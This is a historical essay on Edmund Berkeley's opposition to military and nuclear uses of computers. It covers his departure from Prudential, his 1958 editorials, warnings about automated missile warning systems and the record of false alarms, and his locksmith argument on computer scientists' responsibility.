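# Edmund Berkeley's opposition to military and nuclear uses of computers

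## Berkeley's break with Prudential and his turn to peace work

Edmund Callis Berkeley (1909–1988) was an American actuary, writer and publisher who entered computing in its first years and spent much of his life opposing nuclear war. He initiated the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the first professional society for computing, wrote the first popular book on computers, and for decades edited a magazine for people who built and used them. From 1958 he argued in that magazine that his colleagues shared responsibility for the weapons their machines guided. When he denounced military computing at the ACM's anniversary dinner in 1972, several prominent members walked out.

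Berkeley graduated from Harvard in mathematics in 1930 and, under pressure from his parents to be practical, went into life insurance. He worked for Mutual Life in New York and then, from 1934, for the Prudential Insurance Company in Newark, New Jersey. In 1942 he joined the Navy, which eventually sent him to Howard Aiken's laboratory at Harvard, where he worked on two early automatic calculators, the Mark I and the Mark II. According to *Edmund Berkeley and the Origins of ACM*, a history in Communications of the ACM based largely on his own papers, he stayed only from August 1945 to April 1946 but returned to Prudential with a lasting enthusiasm for computing machinery.

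The ACM came out of that enthusiasm. At a Harvard symposium in January 1947, Samuel Caldwell of MIT, frustrated by the secrecy around military-funded computer projects, appealed for a free exchange of information. Berkeley quoted the appeal in his notice proposing a new society. By August he had letters of interest from 175 people in 64 organisations, and by January 1948 the society had 350 members. He served as its secretary until 1953. But military computing had a place in the ACM from the start. The society held its first official national meeting in December 1947 at the Ballistic Research Laboratories in Aberdeen, Maryland.

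The magazine began as a quarterly list of organisations in the field. By 1951 Berkeley had turned it into a monthly, *Computers and Automation*, which he later renamed *Computers and People*. He wrote some of it under the name Neil Macdonald. He owned the business that published it, so he could print his views on war without anyone's permission, and he did so to the end. IEEE Computer Society's *Edmund C. Berkeley* includes his note from the last issue he contributed to, in early 1988, warning that a nuclear war would leave "zero computer field and zero people".

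### Weapons in *Giant Brains*

Berkeley's first book, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, came out in 1949, the year after he left Prudential. Most of it explains how computers work, but one chapter discusses the social control of such machines. Berkeley advises readers to skip that chapter if they find the subject out of place in a scientific book.

His comments there on weapons are brief and blunt. He wrote that existing weapons and machines could kill most of the people on earth in a day or two. Scientists had used computers, which he called "mechanical brains", on problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles. Automatic control of gunfire had been an important part of winning the Second World War, and he expected it to matter more in any future war. He added that no one could move out of range, because an aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour could reach any place on earth from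 any other in less than 48 hours.

Berkeley feared "antisocial human beings" with access to the controls of machines, and doubted that the machines would endanger people of their own will. His remedy was public control. He thought it reasonable to put all work in the United States on guided missiles and automatic fire control under the Department of Defense. He also proposed an international agency, perhaps part of the United Nations, with power to inspect and control such work anywhere. Because a computer could help to design weapons of mass destruction, the agency's inspectors would also look at the problems that scientists were running on their machines. He offered this scheme for a world in which "men were reasonable", and then spent much of the chapter explaining why they are not, with prejudice as the main reason.

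Berkeley's 1949 book assigns missiles to the Department of Defense, which may surprise readers who know his later speeches. He did not yet ask computer specialists to refuse weapons work or give them any special duty, and the book places "social responsibility" on every member of human society alike. The chapter does show that he was thinking about computers and mass killing at about the time he left Prudential, which matters for the dispute over why he left.

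### Why he left Prudential

The best-known explanation for why Berkeley left Prudential comes from the guide to his papers at the University of Minnesota's Charles Babbage Institute. SNAC's *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, an entry in a shared database of archival biographies, reproduces the guide's account of his life. According to the guide, Berkeley worked after the war on a "hazards project", a Prudential study to identify the greatest modern hazards, and concluded that nuclear war was the greatest. Prudential dropped the project and forbade him to work on it in his own time, fearing that the work would reflect poorly on the company. Berkeley felt a duty to work against nuclear war, and in 1948 he quit and set up his own business.

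Two other archival descriptions give weaker versions of the story. Lott and Gulbronson (2007), in *Guide to the Edmund C. Berkeley papers*, prepared for the Computer History Museum, also report the ban but give no motive for it. A library-catalogue summary, which also appears in SNAC under the heading *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, says that he left after Prudential abandoned the project and does not mention a ban.

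These three accounts seem to share one source. The museum's collection consists mainly of plans, letters and clippings about Berkeley's small robots, most of them from 1951 to 1953, so its archivists are unlikely to have found the story there. Their wording is close to that of the Minnesota guide, and they list the Minnesota papers as a related collection. The catalogue summary describes those same papers. The Minnesota guide covers papers up to 1988, so its present version dates from forty years or more after the resignation, and it cites no letter or memo for its account of the ban. The Minnesota archivists may have relied on a document or on Berkeley's own later recollection.

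Berkeley had told the story differently in 1955, in a report for the 25th anniversary of his Harvard class. Longo (2013) quotes it at length in *On the Procrustean Bed*, a draft of the opening of her biography of him. Berkeley wrote that after the war Prudential gave him some of the most interesting assignments he had ever had, and that he spent about two-thirds of his time finding uses for new electronic equipment. Then "a change of vice-presidents resulted in extensive curtailment of this assignment". He wrote that by leaving he "threw caution to the birds at last" and could for the first time call his soul his own. The passages on Prudential that Longo quotes do not mention the hazards project or nuclear war.

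Papers from the time support his account. Communications of the ACM recounts that a sympathetic vice-president, Harry Volk, had let Berkeley investigate what current science could do for the company, and that Berkeley used this freedom to promote computers. He calculated that an electronic machine would save 230,000 hours of labour a year on monthly premium bills alone. In August 1947 Prudential placed a $20,000 study contract with the company of J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the designers of the wartime ENIAC computer. The work ran late, which hurt Berkeley's standing. Meanwhile Volk had left, and the new vice-president, F. B. Gerhard, was less interested in the project. Berkeley noted that Gerhard's philosophy was "hard to deal with" in a job like his, and in July 1948 he resigned.

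Berkeley had long been thinking of leaving Prudential. In December 1946 he drafted a plan for a consulting firm, E. C. Berkeley and Associates, and listed the things holding him back, including "Prudential hold". He had a wife and two children, and he stayed for another year and a half.

The website History-Computer gives a third explanation, that the cut in his assignment was followed by other disagreements, especially over the book he was writing. The site gives no source for this. If it is right, it would bring the other two accounts closer together, since the book was presumably *Giant Brains*, which has a chapter on weapons.

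Berkeley's own notes from the summer of 1948 support the account of his quarrel with Gerhard, but nothing comparable supports the ban. There is still evidence for the hazards project. *Edmund Berkeley and the Social Responsibility of Computer Professionals* (Longo, 2015) includes a section on "Future Catastrophe Hazards" in its chapter on 1945 to 1948, which places such work in his time at Prudential. If computers took two-thirds of his time, a third remained for other work, and one unsympathetic vice-president could easily have cut both. Most likely, Berkeley, who had wanted his independence since 1946, left when his superiors curtailed the work he cared about, including the study of hazards. Prudential may also have tried to control what he did in the evenings, but the only evidence for that so far is a single late statement.

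### Caution in the McCarthy years

Berkeley may have left nuclear war out of his autobiography in 1955 because opposition to the bomb could attract suspicion. Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies had spent years accusing Americans of communist sympathies. Berkeley wrote in the class report that he no longer spoke out as freely as he used to because of McCarthy and others who promoted "guilt by association".

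Berkeley had reason to worry. Longo devotes a chapter to "National Security Investigations, 1948–1955", and she obtained his FBI file through a freedom-of-information request. In her earlier draft, she names him as one of the many people whose lives were affected by security hearings held out of public view, unlike the famous hearing that ended the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's government career.

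But caution can explain only what Berkeley left out, not the story about the vice-presidents, because he was complaining about Gerhard in 1948, two years before McCarthy became a national figure. Nor does the rest of the class report read as if he was hiding his opinions. Berkeley wrote that he was convinced "the Russians will never start a shooting war with the United States". He explained that the Russians believed they had world-beating ideas, and that no war could any longer be won with bombs or other hardware. To defeat the Americans over the next hundred years, they need only let them go on watching television. Longo thinks the whole entry was worded to avoid arousing suspicion about Berkeley's loyalty. If so, it was poorly done, since an old insurance study of modern dangers would have been much safer to mention than these views. Perhaps he left the study out because he thought a class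 report was the wrong place to air a grievance against a former employer.

To many Americans in 1955, Berkeley's prediction that the Soviet Union would never start a war with the United States would have sounded naive at best. The Soviet Union had taken control of Eastern Europe, built its own nuclear weapons and backed North Korea in a war that had ended only two years earlier. Even Longo, who is sympathetic to Berkeley, calls Soviet expansion after 1945 a credible threat to American security. Berkeley's prediction proved correct, but he may not have been right about the reason. Supporters of nuclear deterrence credit the certainty of retaliation with the weapons he opposed. His belief helps explain his later campaign, since if the Soviet Union was never going to attack deliberately, missiles kept ready to retaliate added danger and gave no protection.

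Berkeley's other much-quoted statement from these years appeared in "Machine 'Intelligence'", an article in the January 1952 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. He mentioned military code-breaking machines and added that he knew very little about them, being one of those "who do not wish to be contaminated with classified information". The remark shows that by 1952 he was keeping his distance from secret military computing and was willing to say so in print. IEEE Computer Society presents it as a sign of his pacifism, which may read too much into it. Berkeley had founded a society on an appeal for the free exchange of information, and an engineer with no objection to armies could have disliked classified work just as much.

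### From robot kits to SANE

If Berkeley left Prudential to fight nuclear war, his approach was indirect. For the next ten years he worked as a consultant, wrote books, ran correspondence courses and sold plans and kits for small machines such as Simon, a simple relay computer that two Columbia University students and a mechanic helped him finish in 1950. According to the Minnesota guide that SNAC reproduces, he did most of this work on the premise that helping ordinary people to think logically would lead to the end of the nuclear threat. He had shown a similar faith in reasoning as a young man during the New Deal, when he hoped that mathematicians could use scientific methods to find and correct the faults of industrial capitalism.

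According to Longo, Berkeley had the same hope for the robot kits, some of which sold for $20. He believed that people who built them would learn sound reasoning and apply it to social questions for the general good. Instead, he saw computer scientists taking on more and more weapons work. Berkeley took some military money himself. At some point he consulted part-time on a Navy-funded project about computer-assisted explanation and the programming language LISP, which was far removed from weapons work.

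Longo dates Berkeley's active anti-war work from 1958. That year Berkeley began to publish editorials on the social responsibility of computer scientists and became involved with the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), a disarmament group formed the year before and led by the magazine editor Norman Cousins. By 1959 he was on its national board of directors. He wrote to newspapers and members of the government, gave talks on disarmament, and published the newsletter of SANE's Greater Boston branch. He also worked with the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation.

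The suspicions of the McCarthy years persisted, and in 1960 a controversy broke out over whether there were communists in SANE. Berkeley corresponded about it with Cousins and with the chemist Linus Pauling, one of the best-known opponents of nuclear testing. Berkeley later published a newsletter for another group, the Boston Committee for Disarmament and Peace. According to Longo, he learned from his years in these organisations that rallying people to the cause of peace often brought political scrutiny.

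## Why Berkeley thought computers made nuclear war more likely

In March 1958, Berkeley published a feature titled "Destruction of Civilized Existence by Automatic Computing Controls" in *Computers and Automation*, at the end of a mostly cheerful survey of new uses for computers. In it, he reprinted newspaper reports of warnings by an admiral and a rocket engineer and added a short comment of his own.

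Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, had told a Senate subcommittee that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy each other. He expected the stand-off to last for generations and said people would have to "learn to live with" the possibility that "some madman" would press the button and wipe out the Northern Hemisphere. He thought the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would be prudent about starting a war. The excerpts from Burke that Berkeley printed do not mention computers, so Berkeley's title better describes the second warning, by William Pickering, head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology.

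### Pickering's warning

Pickering began with the speed of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a hydrogen bomb to a city on another continent in under thirty minutes. A country that waited for the enemy's missiles to land might lose its own on the ground. According to Pickering, military strategists had concluded that the only answer was to threaten immediate and total retaliation, which meant firing back while the enemy's missiles were still in the air.

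To do that, planners needed long-range radar to detect an object and a computer to work out whether it was an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft or a meteor. If the computer identified an enemy missile, a communications network would alert the target cities and order the retaliatory missiles to launch. Pickering thought this left no time for a person to intervene. An observer who cried "Stop, let me check the calculations" would already be too late, with his launching site destroyed and the war lost.

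A government's good sense would therefore no longer protect anyone, because the government would have committed itself in advance to relying on its equipment and a few technicians. Each country would also depend on the other side's computers, which it could neither inspect nor repair. Pickering wrote that the failure of "a handful of vacuum tubes and transistors" could decide the fate of civilisation. He offered no remedy, and thought that if international tension lasted for any length of time, equipment failure was "almost inevitable" and mutual destruction could not be avoided.

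In the mid-1950s, Time's *Missiles Away* reported that engineers working on missiles feared someone would mistake a meteor for an attack and have no time to check. In their scenario a low-ranking officer still made the decision to fire, while Pickering's later scenario removed the officer from that decision.

In his own comment, Berkeley compared his readers to the Romans of Pompeii, who lived comfortably below Vesuvius, thought it extinct, and were surprised when it erupted. He asked whether Burke and Pickering were wrong and, if they were right, whether people would take "urgent steps by negotiation and agreement" to make sure that nobody ever used computers in this way. He added no technical argument and did not dispute Pickering's forecast.

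Two months later, Berkeley retold the forecast under the name Neil Macdonald in the May 1958 issue of *Computers and Automation*. He imagined that a meteor or a badly maintained computer in a distant country would cause a false report of a missile. Fewer than ten bombs would then kill at least 20 million people in New York, Chicago, Moscow and Leningrad. He wrongly wrote that this would exceed all the deaths of the Second World War, which historians generally put at more than twice that number.

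### An illustration of the odds

Neither Pickering nor Berkeley put a number on the risk, but invented figures can show how a small risk builds up. If a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, and each alarm has a 1-in-100 chance of leading to a launch, the chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99. The chance of getting through fifty years safely is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the chance of an accidental war within that time is about 40%.

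In a fully automatic system of the kind Pickering described, every alarm that looked like an attack would cause a launch, and war would come in the first year. The 1-in-100 figure applies only if something stops the other ninety-nine alarms. If officers also check the warnings and catch nine out of ten of the alarms that would still have led to war, the fifty-year risk falls from 40% to about 5%. If they catch ninety-nine out of a hundred, it falls to about 0.5%.

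These calculations assume that the alarms are independent and that officers check each one equally well. But officers who already expect an attack will probably find a false report easier to believe. Suppose forty-nine of the fifty alarms carry only the lowest risk, but one arrives during a crisis and has a 1-in-10 chance of leading to war. The total risk rises from 0.5% to just over 10%, and nearly all of it comes from that one alarm.

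One alarm a year is a reasonable guess for the American system around 1980. After two false alerts in June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee had two of its members investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists four occasions in 1979 and 1980 when a warning was serious enough to bring in senior officers. Three were false alarms, and the fourth was a real Soviet launch for troop training. The 1-in-100 figure has no such support, because no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch and so nobody can measure how often one would.

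### Missiles without computers

Berkeley wrote in the April 1958 issue of *Computers and Automation* that if the "computer art" vanished at that moment, the whole threat of nuclear ICBMs would vanish with it, because "there would be no way to direct them to a target".

Three months earlier, in January 1958, two writers from the Sperry Gyroscope Company had explained how such guidance worked in Berkeley's own magazine, *Computers and Automation*. They described inertial navigation, in which a missile finds its way without radio signals or star sightings. Gyroscopes keep a small platform steady, and accelerometers on the platform measure every change in the missile's motion. The system adds up those changes to get the missile's velocity, adds up the velocity to get the distance travelled, and then uses spherical trigonometry to find the missile's position over the earth.

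All of this is computation, so Berkeley was right if "computer art" included every device that calculates. But the Sperry engineers still relied largely on analog devices, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages or the angle of a shaft. They expected later systems to be digital because analog methods were nearing the limit of their accuracy. Accuracy also depended heavily on mechanical workmanship. A speck of dandruff on a bearing could cause an error of several miles at the end of a 5,000-mile flight. Losing only digital computers would probably have made the first ICBMs less accurate but not useless, since a hydrogen bomb does not have to land very close to a city to destroy it.

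Bombers are a bigger problem for the claim, because each side could have used them to destroy the other's cities without computers. In early 1958 the ICBM was still mostly a prospect. Berkeley had reprinted a Manchester Guardian comment that one American ICBM after another had ended up in the sea or in flames on its launching platform. The nuclear threat then came from crewed aircraft. An article in the March issue reported that the first airborne digital computer in production was for fighters that intercept bombers, and only proposed using it in bombers themselves.

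Berkeley's case would have been stronger if he had claimed only that computers made possible a weapon that left commanders half an hour to think and could not be recalled. A bomber would have taken hours to reach its target, and commanders could have called it back.

### Sutro's reply

In the May issue, Louis Sutro, a reader in Needham, Massachusetts, responded to the March feature. He thanked Berkeley for printing the two warnings but thought the facts in them "need not lead to their conclusions". He agreed that it was unintelligent to join nuclear weapons to unreliable controls, but suggested that people might not be able to help it by themselves. He cited W. Ross Ashby, a writer on automata who held that computing equipment would increasingly amplify human intelligence. Sutro wanted such machines to help people in key government posts act more intelligently.

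He offered two guesses at what might follow. One was a worldwide system, which nobody has built, that would watch for preparations for war and shoot down missiles from any country. The other was duplicate controls on both sides' missiles, so that a single fault could not set them off. This second idea directly addressed Pickering's argument, which was based on the failure of a few parts, because engineers can guard against such failures with spare parts and cross-checks.

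The American warning system later relied on a form of redundancy. Hart and Goldwater describe satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars that track the missile, so that one kind of sensor provides a check on the other. Redundancy works less well against a design mistake, since two copies of the same radar will make the same error. Borning (1987) adds in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that computers are essential to the monitoring systems that verify arms control agreements, which supports Sutro's wider point. Berkeley had asked for such agreements.

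### The record of false alarms

The first well-known false alarm came less than three years after Pickering's warning. On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, received a warning of a massive Soviet missile attack with a stated certainty of 99.9%. No part had failed. Borning writes that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. Khrushchev was visiting the United Nations in New York that day, which made a Soviet attack hard to believe. Staff recognised the error. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some accounts describe calm checking and others "a sense of panic". Engineers had a fix within a few weeks.

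A real equipment failure followed on 24 November 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. According to a New York Times report quoted in Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War*, an electronic system at the North American defence command broke down, and for four minutes the United States seemed to be under attack. Crews rushed aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs on to runways around the world. The head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, suspected a signal failure and did not alert the President. He said afterwards that only the President could start a missile countdown.

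On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning displays. The displays showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers ended the alert after about six minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Borning blames human error, and the newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. But the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

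The alarm of 3 June 1980 came closest to the failure that Pickering had imagined. At 2:26 in the morning, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and more eighteen seconds later. Duty officers sent about a hundred B-52 bomber crews to start their engines. The cause was apparently a 46-cent chip in a computer that passed NORAD's findings to other command posts. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent messages in the same form as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos. The designers had left out the standard methods for catching such errors, and NORAD's staff had no display of what their own computer was sending.

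The officers doubted the report because the sensors had detected no missiles, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. They cancelled the alert after a little over three minutes, by Borning's account.

A false alarm also woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. His military assistant, William Odom, called to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 article dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because Brzezinski took the call at three in the morning, and the November alarm began shortly before nine, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

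The Soviet warning system also failed in September 1983, when its satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false because he could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

Pickering was right that warning equipment would fail, and that a trivial part could cause an alarm. He was wrong that mutual destruction would follow, mainly because neither government let machines make the decision. There was also more time than he thought. By the early 1960s radar gave about fifteen minutes' warning of an ICBM, and satellites later gave 25 to 30. The officers of 1979 and 1980 needed only a few minutes to find the contradiction in their data. He was closer to right about missiles fired from submarines near the coast, where the warning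 could be as short as three minutes. In another false alarm, in October 1979, a falling piece of a rocket looked on radar like a missile fired off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Odom told Brzezinski it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had come nowhere near launching in June 1980, because people had correctly judged that the information was false. Borning agreed about the incident but worried that officers would be slower to blame the computer in a crisis. Each side might also notice the other's preparations and raise its own readiness. When reporters asked an Assistant Secretary of Defense about that danger, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question." The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same alarms could have ended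 worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence against Berkeley. Even at the illustration's risk of 1 in 100 a year, the world would have had a 60% chance of avoiding nuclear war for fifty years. The record does count against his acceptance of Pickering's "cannot be avoided". It also suggests a remedy he overlooked in March 1958, which was to keep people in the chain and give them independent sources to compare.

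Automation did go further in one case, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, a semi-automatic system built in the 1980s to strike back if an American attack killed the country's leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. This left very few people to object. But Perimeter reportedly required explosions, so a mistaken radar report alone would not have set it off.

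The pressure to fire before the enemy's missiles land has outlasted the Cold War. A country can wait out an attack and retaliate with surviving weapons, such as missiles on submarines, but the United States has kept the option of launching on warning. George W. Bush, as a candidate, warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert could lead to an accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for less reliance on launching under attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), neither changed the posture as president.

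## His argument that computer scientists share responsibility for weapons

In January 1958, two months before he printed Pickering's warning, Berkeley began asking his readers about their own part in the arms race. Mrs P. Cammer of Huntington, New York, had written to *Computers and Automation* that computers interested her only so far as they could "better the human lot". She thought them, on the whole, more of a curse than a blessing, and called it an outrage for great minds to work on devices for hydrogen bombs and "the tribe of idiot missiles". She enclosed a clipping about a plan to cut $600 million from farm programmes and spend it on missiles.

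Berkeley printed her letter under the heading "Curse or Blessing?" and added several questions, including one that occupied him for the rest of the year, about what responsibility scientists had for the things they developed. He complained that hundreds of American magazines either agreed with the government's basic policies or left out controversial subjects. He named three that accepted some responsibility for the social effects of such work, the *New Yorker*, the *Saturday Review* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He asked readers to send him a postcard marked YES if they wanted to discuss the social responsibility of computer scientists, or NO if they wanted to stick to the technical side. He titled his February editorial "Cooperation in Horror".

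### What a computer scientist could do

By mid-February eight readers had voted, all of them for discussion, but not all wanted the same discussion. Robert Huhn of Newark, Delaware, wanted the magazine to leave rockets, missiles and hydrogen bombs to people in those fields unless it absolutely had to mention them. Norman Polster of Southampton, Pennsylvania, thought a scientist had a special moral responsibility because his inventions could do so much damage. He wrote that it was not enough to stay in a job you felt was morally wrong and try to change the result as a citizen.

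Berkeley printed the letters in the April issue of *Computers and Automation* and rejected Huhn's limit. He wrote that computer scientists had a social responsibility in every field where computers seemed essential to success. His examples were economic planning, radar warning systems that respond automatically to an attack, and the guidance of missiles and supersonic aircraft.

He then listed four things that a computer scientist could do:

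1. He could think about which uses of computers were right and wrong, though this would take time away from designing circuits.
2. He could discuss the question with other people, even though employers expected a good "organization man" to accept the standards of his team.
3. He could refuse to do what he thought was wrong and accept the consequences, "harsh though they may be".
4. He could write to Congressmen and organise with others.

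Berkeley left it to each person's conscience whether to refuse missile work. The only work he condemned outright was on computing systems for spreading poison gas. In May he argued that computer scientists had a duty to look into the matter, whatever their consciences told them.

### Three objections from readers

The May article runs over eight pages of *Computers and Automation*, and Berkeley signed it Neil Macdonald. He took the phrase "Logic and Common Sense" in its title from a complaint by Edward Jordan of Poughkeepsie, New York, who thought an occasional article on the subject worthwhile but found that writers usually treated it with too much emotion and too little logic.

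Berkeley replied that a magazine should discuss a subject as often as its importance deserves, and that the uses of computers in society were becoming more important. More than five million Americans were out of work, and he wanted computer scientists to apply their machines to the recession as they had already applied them to falling sales in large companies. He argued that they should not wait to be asked, since they had once approached businesses that did not know they wanted computers. Although he opposed nuclear weapons, he also cited the atomic scientists who had persuaded President Roosevelt to start the Manhattan Project, which built the first ones.

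Carl Berkley of Great Notch, New Jersey, objected that computer scientists were no better qualified in the social sciences than anyone else. Berkeley answered that a mathematician can usually do good work on a new problem after studying it for a few days, and that someone trained in probability could use data on radioactive fallout, or on the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, to estimate the danger. This nearly describes Berkeley himself, an actuary who had apparently studied hazards at Prudential. But he made the task sound too easy when he called these simple questions of probability "founded on universal laws of nature". Actuaries can estimate deaths from fire because they have records of many fires, but there were no such records for nuclear war, and the chance of one depended on what a few leaders would do in a crisis.

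Herbert Keller of New York raised an objection that was harder to answer. He thought that computer scientists had no special responsibilities, "just the responsibilities of all scientists and citizens". Berkeley replied that they already accepted some special duties, such as judging a machine's design on its merits and being loyal to their employers, colleagues and customers. The customers often included the military. He asked whether computer scientists also owed something to their country "as distinct from the government", and to mankind. He answered with a story.

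### The locksmith

A stranger asks a skilled locksmith to make a key for a safe but will not say whose safe it is. The stranger offers good pay, all the tools the locksmith wants, fascinating scientific problems, and permission to publish any papers that do not reveal too much. The locksmith must go to the safe blindfolded. He wonders about the secrecy, but earning a living is hard, and he tells himself that the stranger would "just get another locksmith".

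After several years he opens the safe. The stranger pays him, sends him away and warns him not to talk. A few weeks later he reads in the newspaper that the safe held a device for steering flying weapons, which ranged "from the size of a wasp to the size of an eagle". The stranger can use them to find and kill any person or destroy any city, and he has ordered the whole world to obey him.

Berkeley drew his conclusion from the story in four steps:

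1. Starting an aggressive war is a crime, and following someone else's orders is no complete excuse for taking part. Berkeley relied here on *Tyranny on Trial* (1954), a book on the Nuremberg trial by Whitney Harris, one of the American prosecutors.
2. A locksmith must satisfy himself that a customer has a right to have a safe opened. The more valuable the contents, the more carefully he must check.
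3. An ICBM with a hydrogen warhead needs the people who make the warhead, the people who make the rocket motors, and the computer scientists who make the guidance system. Without any one of these groups there is no weapon.
4. Computer scientists must therefore judge the customer, and this duty is greater than that of most other citizens.

Berkeley thought the customer, a government, might hide its purpose or, if its leaders had something like paranoia, not understand it. He therefore wanted computer scientists to judge governments by what they did, and he proposed four tests for an arms race between two countries. Did either country have armed bases surrounding the other? Was it expanding or reducing its forces and its nuclear tests? Did it claim territory or political changes that it could probably get only by force? Could its economy stay healthy without heavy preparations for war?

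These are reasonable questions, but the answers would not have settled much in 1958. The United States did badly on the first test because it had bases in several countries near the Soviet Union, which had nothing comparable near the United States. Yet none of the four tests covers invasions of neighbouring countries, and Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising only eighteen months before. Berkeley offered the tests as part of a longer list, so he might have added one on invasions. A bigger difficulty is that a country may expand its forces because it plans an attack or because it fears one, and the two look much the same from outside.

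### Nuremberg and deterrence

Most of Berkeley's readers who worked on missiles would have said they were helping to prevent a war. The Nuremberg tribunal had tried men for planning and starting one, and it did not treat building weapons as a crime in itself. It acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, the banker and minister who had helped finance German rearmament, because the prosecution had not proved that he did so as part of a plan for aggressive war.

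Another trial, which Berkeley did not mention, supports his argument better. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced two businessmen to death for supplying poison gas to concentration camps. A supplier can therefore share the guilt for what a customer does. But the court convicted them because it found they had known what the gas was for, and an American engineer in 1958 had no such knowledge of a planned attack on the Soviet Union.

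Berkeley quoted a passage in which Harris conceded that aggressive war is hard to define in close cases and claimed only that courts can recognise clear ones. A missile that a government promises to fire only in retaliation is at best a close case.

Berkeley's second argument does not depend on Nuremberg. If a mistaken warning could start a war, as Pickering feared, then a missile was dangerous even if the government that held it meant no harm. The locksmith story does not fit this danger, because checking the customer's honesty would not reveal it. A closer comparison is an engineer who builds an unsafe boiler for an honest factory owner. The engineer clearly has a special responsibility because he understands boilers.

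### The argument of the beard

Near the end of the article, Berkeley brought in the danger of accidents with an idea from the textbook *Applied Logic* by Little, Wilson and Moore. One whisker is not a beard, and nobody can say exactly how many whiskers make one. It is a fallacy, which the book calls "the argument of the beard," to conclude from this that there is no real difference between having a beard and not having one. According to the textbook, people often use this fallacy to justify unethical conduct, since each step seems only slightly worse than the one before.

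Berkeley imagined four computer scientists who each justify their military work. One works on an early-warning radar network and says he is helping to defend his country. Another designs the guidance for a missile that can shoot down enemy missiles, and says he is doing nothing worse than the man working on the radar. A third works on the guidance of an ICBM, which his country will launch only if an enemy ICBM is on its way. The last computes how poison gas spreads, and is sure that his country will use gas only if the enemy does. Then a false report triggers a missile launch and, Berkeley wrote, "all these fine differences count for nothing".

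The example shows well how a decent person might end up working on poison gas. It is less convincing as logic, because Berkeley made a version of the mistake he was warning against. He inferred from the lack of sharp boundaries between the four jobs that the differences between them are trifling. Although a warning radar can cause a false alarm, it can also show that an alarm is false, as American radars did in 1979 and 1980. An engineer who made such radars more reliable reduced the danger that Berkeley feared.

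Berkeley also used the phrase more broadly, to mean failing to notice that the world has changed. He compared his readers to the British and French governments that let Hitler take the Sudetenland in 1938. Supporters of deterrence drew the opposite lesson from Munich, that democracies should arm in time. Berkeley was more persuasive when he admitted that he shared this weakness, writing that he kept hoping "I shall wake up from the bad dream I am having".

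### Looking, refusing and being replaced

A computer scientist could have a duty to examine his customer without having a duty to refuse the work. A locksmith who cannot find out who owns a safe should leave it shut, because the owner loses little by waiting. An engineer who is unsure about his government's intentions has no such safe choice, because working on the missile may help to start a war, but if enough engineers refuse, they may leave their country open to attack. Berkeley never said what a computer scientist should do if the tests gave a mixed result. He ended by calling for a committee of computer scientists to think the matter through, and the ACM appointed one the next month.

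He did not directly answer the locksmith's excuse either. He wrote that without the computer scientist "the safe cannot be opened", which is true of the profession but not of any one member. M. D. Witty, a management consultant, estimated in the December issue, *1958 Pictorial Report on the Computer Field* (1958), that about 46,000 engineers worked in computers and related electronics. An employer could replace one of them, though perhaps not quickly, since Witty also reported a "critical need" for more engineers, mainly for military work. Because of this shortage, a few thousand engineers acting together could have delayed the missile programme. The excuse is therefore a good reason to organise, which was the fourth item on Berkeley's April list. It also does not weaken Polster's view, because he wanted scientists to judge their work for the sake of their "own moral strength", whether or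 not anyone else would take the job.

By December Berkeley had moved closer to Keller's view. In a statement of his magazine's policy, he wrote that scientists had the same kind of responsibility as all human beings, but that their special knowledge gave them a special duty "to be informed and to spread information". This position is easier to defend than the locksmith story, because if being necessary to a weapon were enough to create a special duty, the machinists who made the gyroscopes would have it too.

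### How readers and editors responded

In April Berkeley had sent a ballot to some 18,000 computer people. Within two weeks he had 365 replies, 148 of them with the ballot left blank. Of the 217 people who voted, 118 wanted the magazine to discuss social responsibility, 83 wanted it to keep to technical subjects, and 16 gave other views. Berkeley concluded that a majority of his readers were in favour of the discussion. The result cannot support that conclusion, because only about 1 in 80 of the people he wrote to had voted, and he was inviting many of them to subscribe. He also had not asked whether computer scientists were responsible for weapons, so someone who thought they were not could still have voted to discuss social responsibility.

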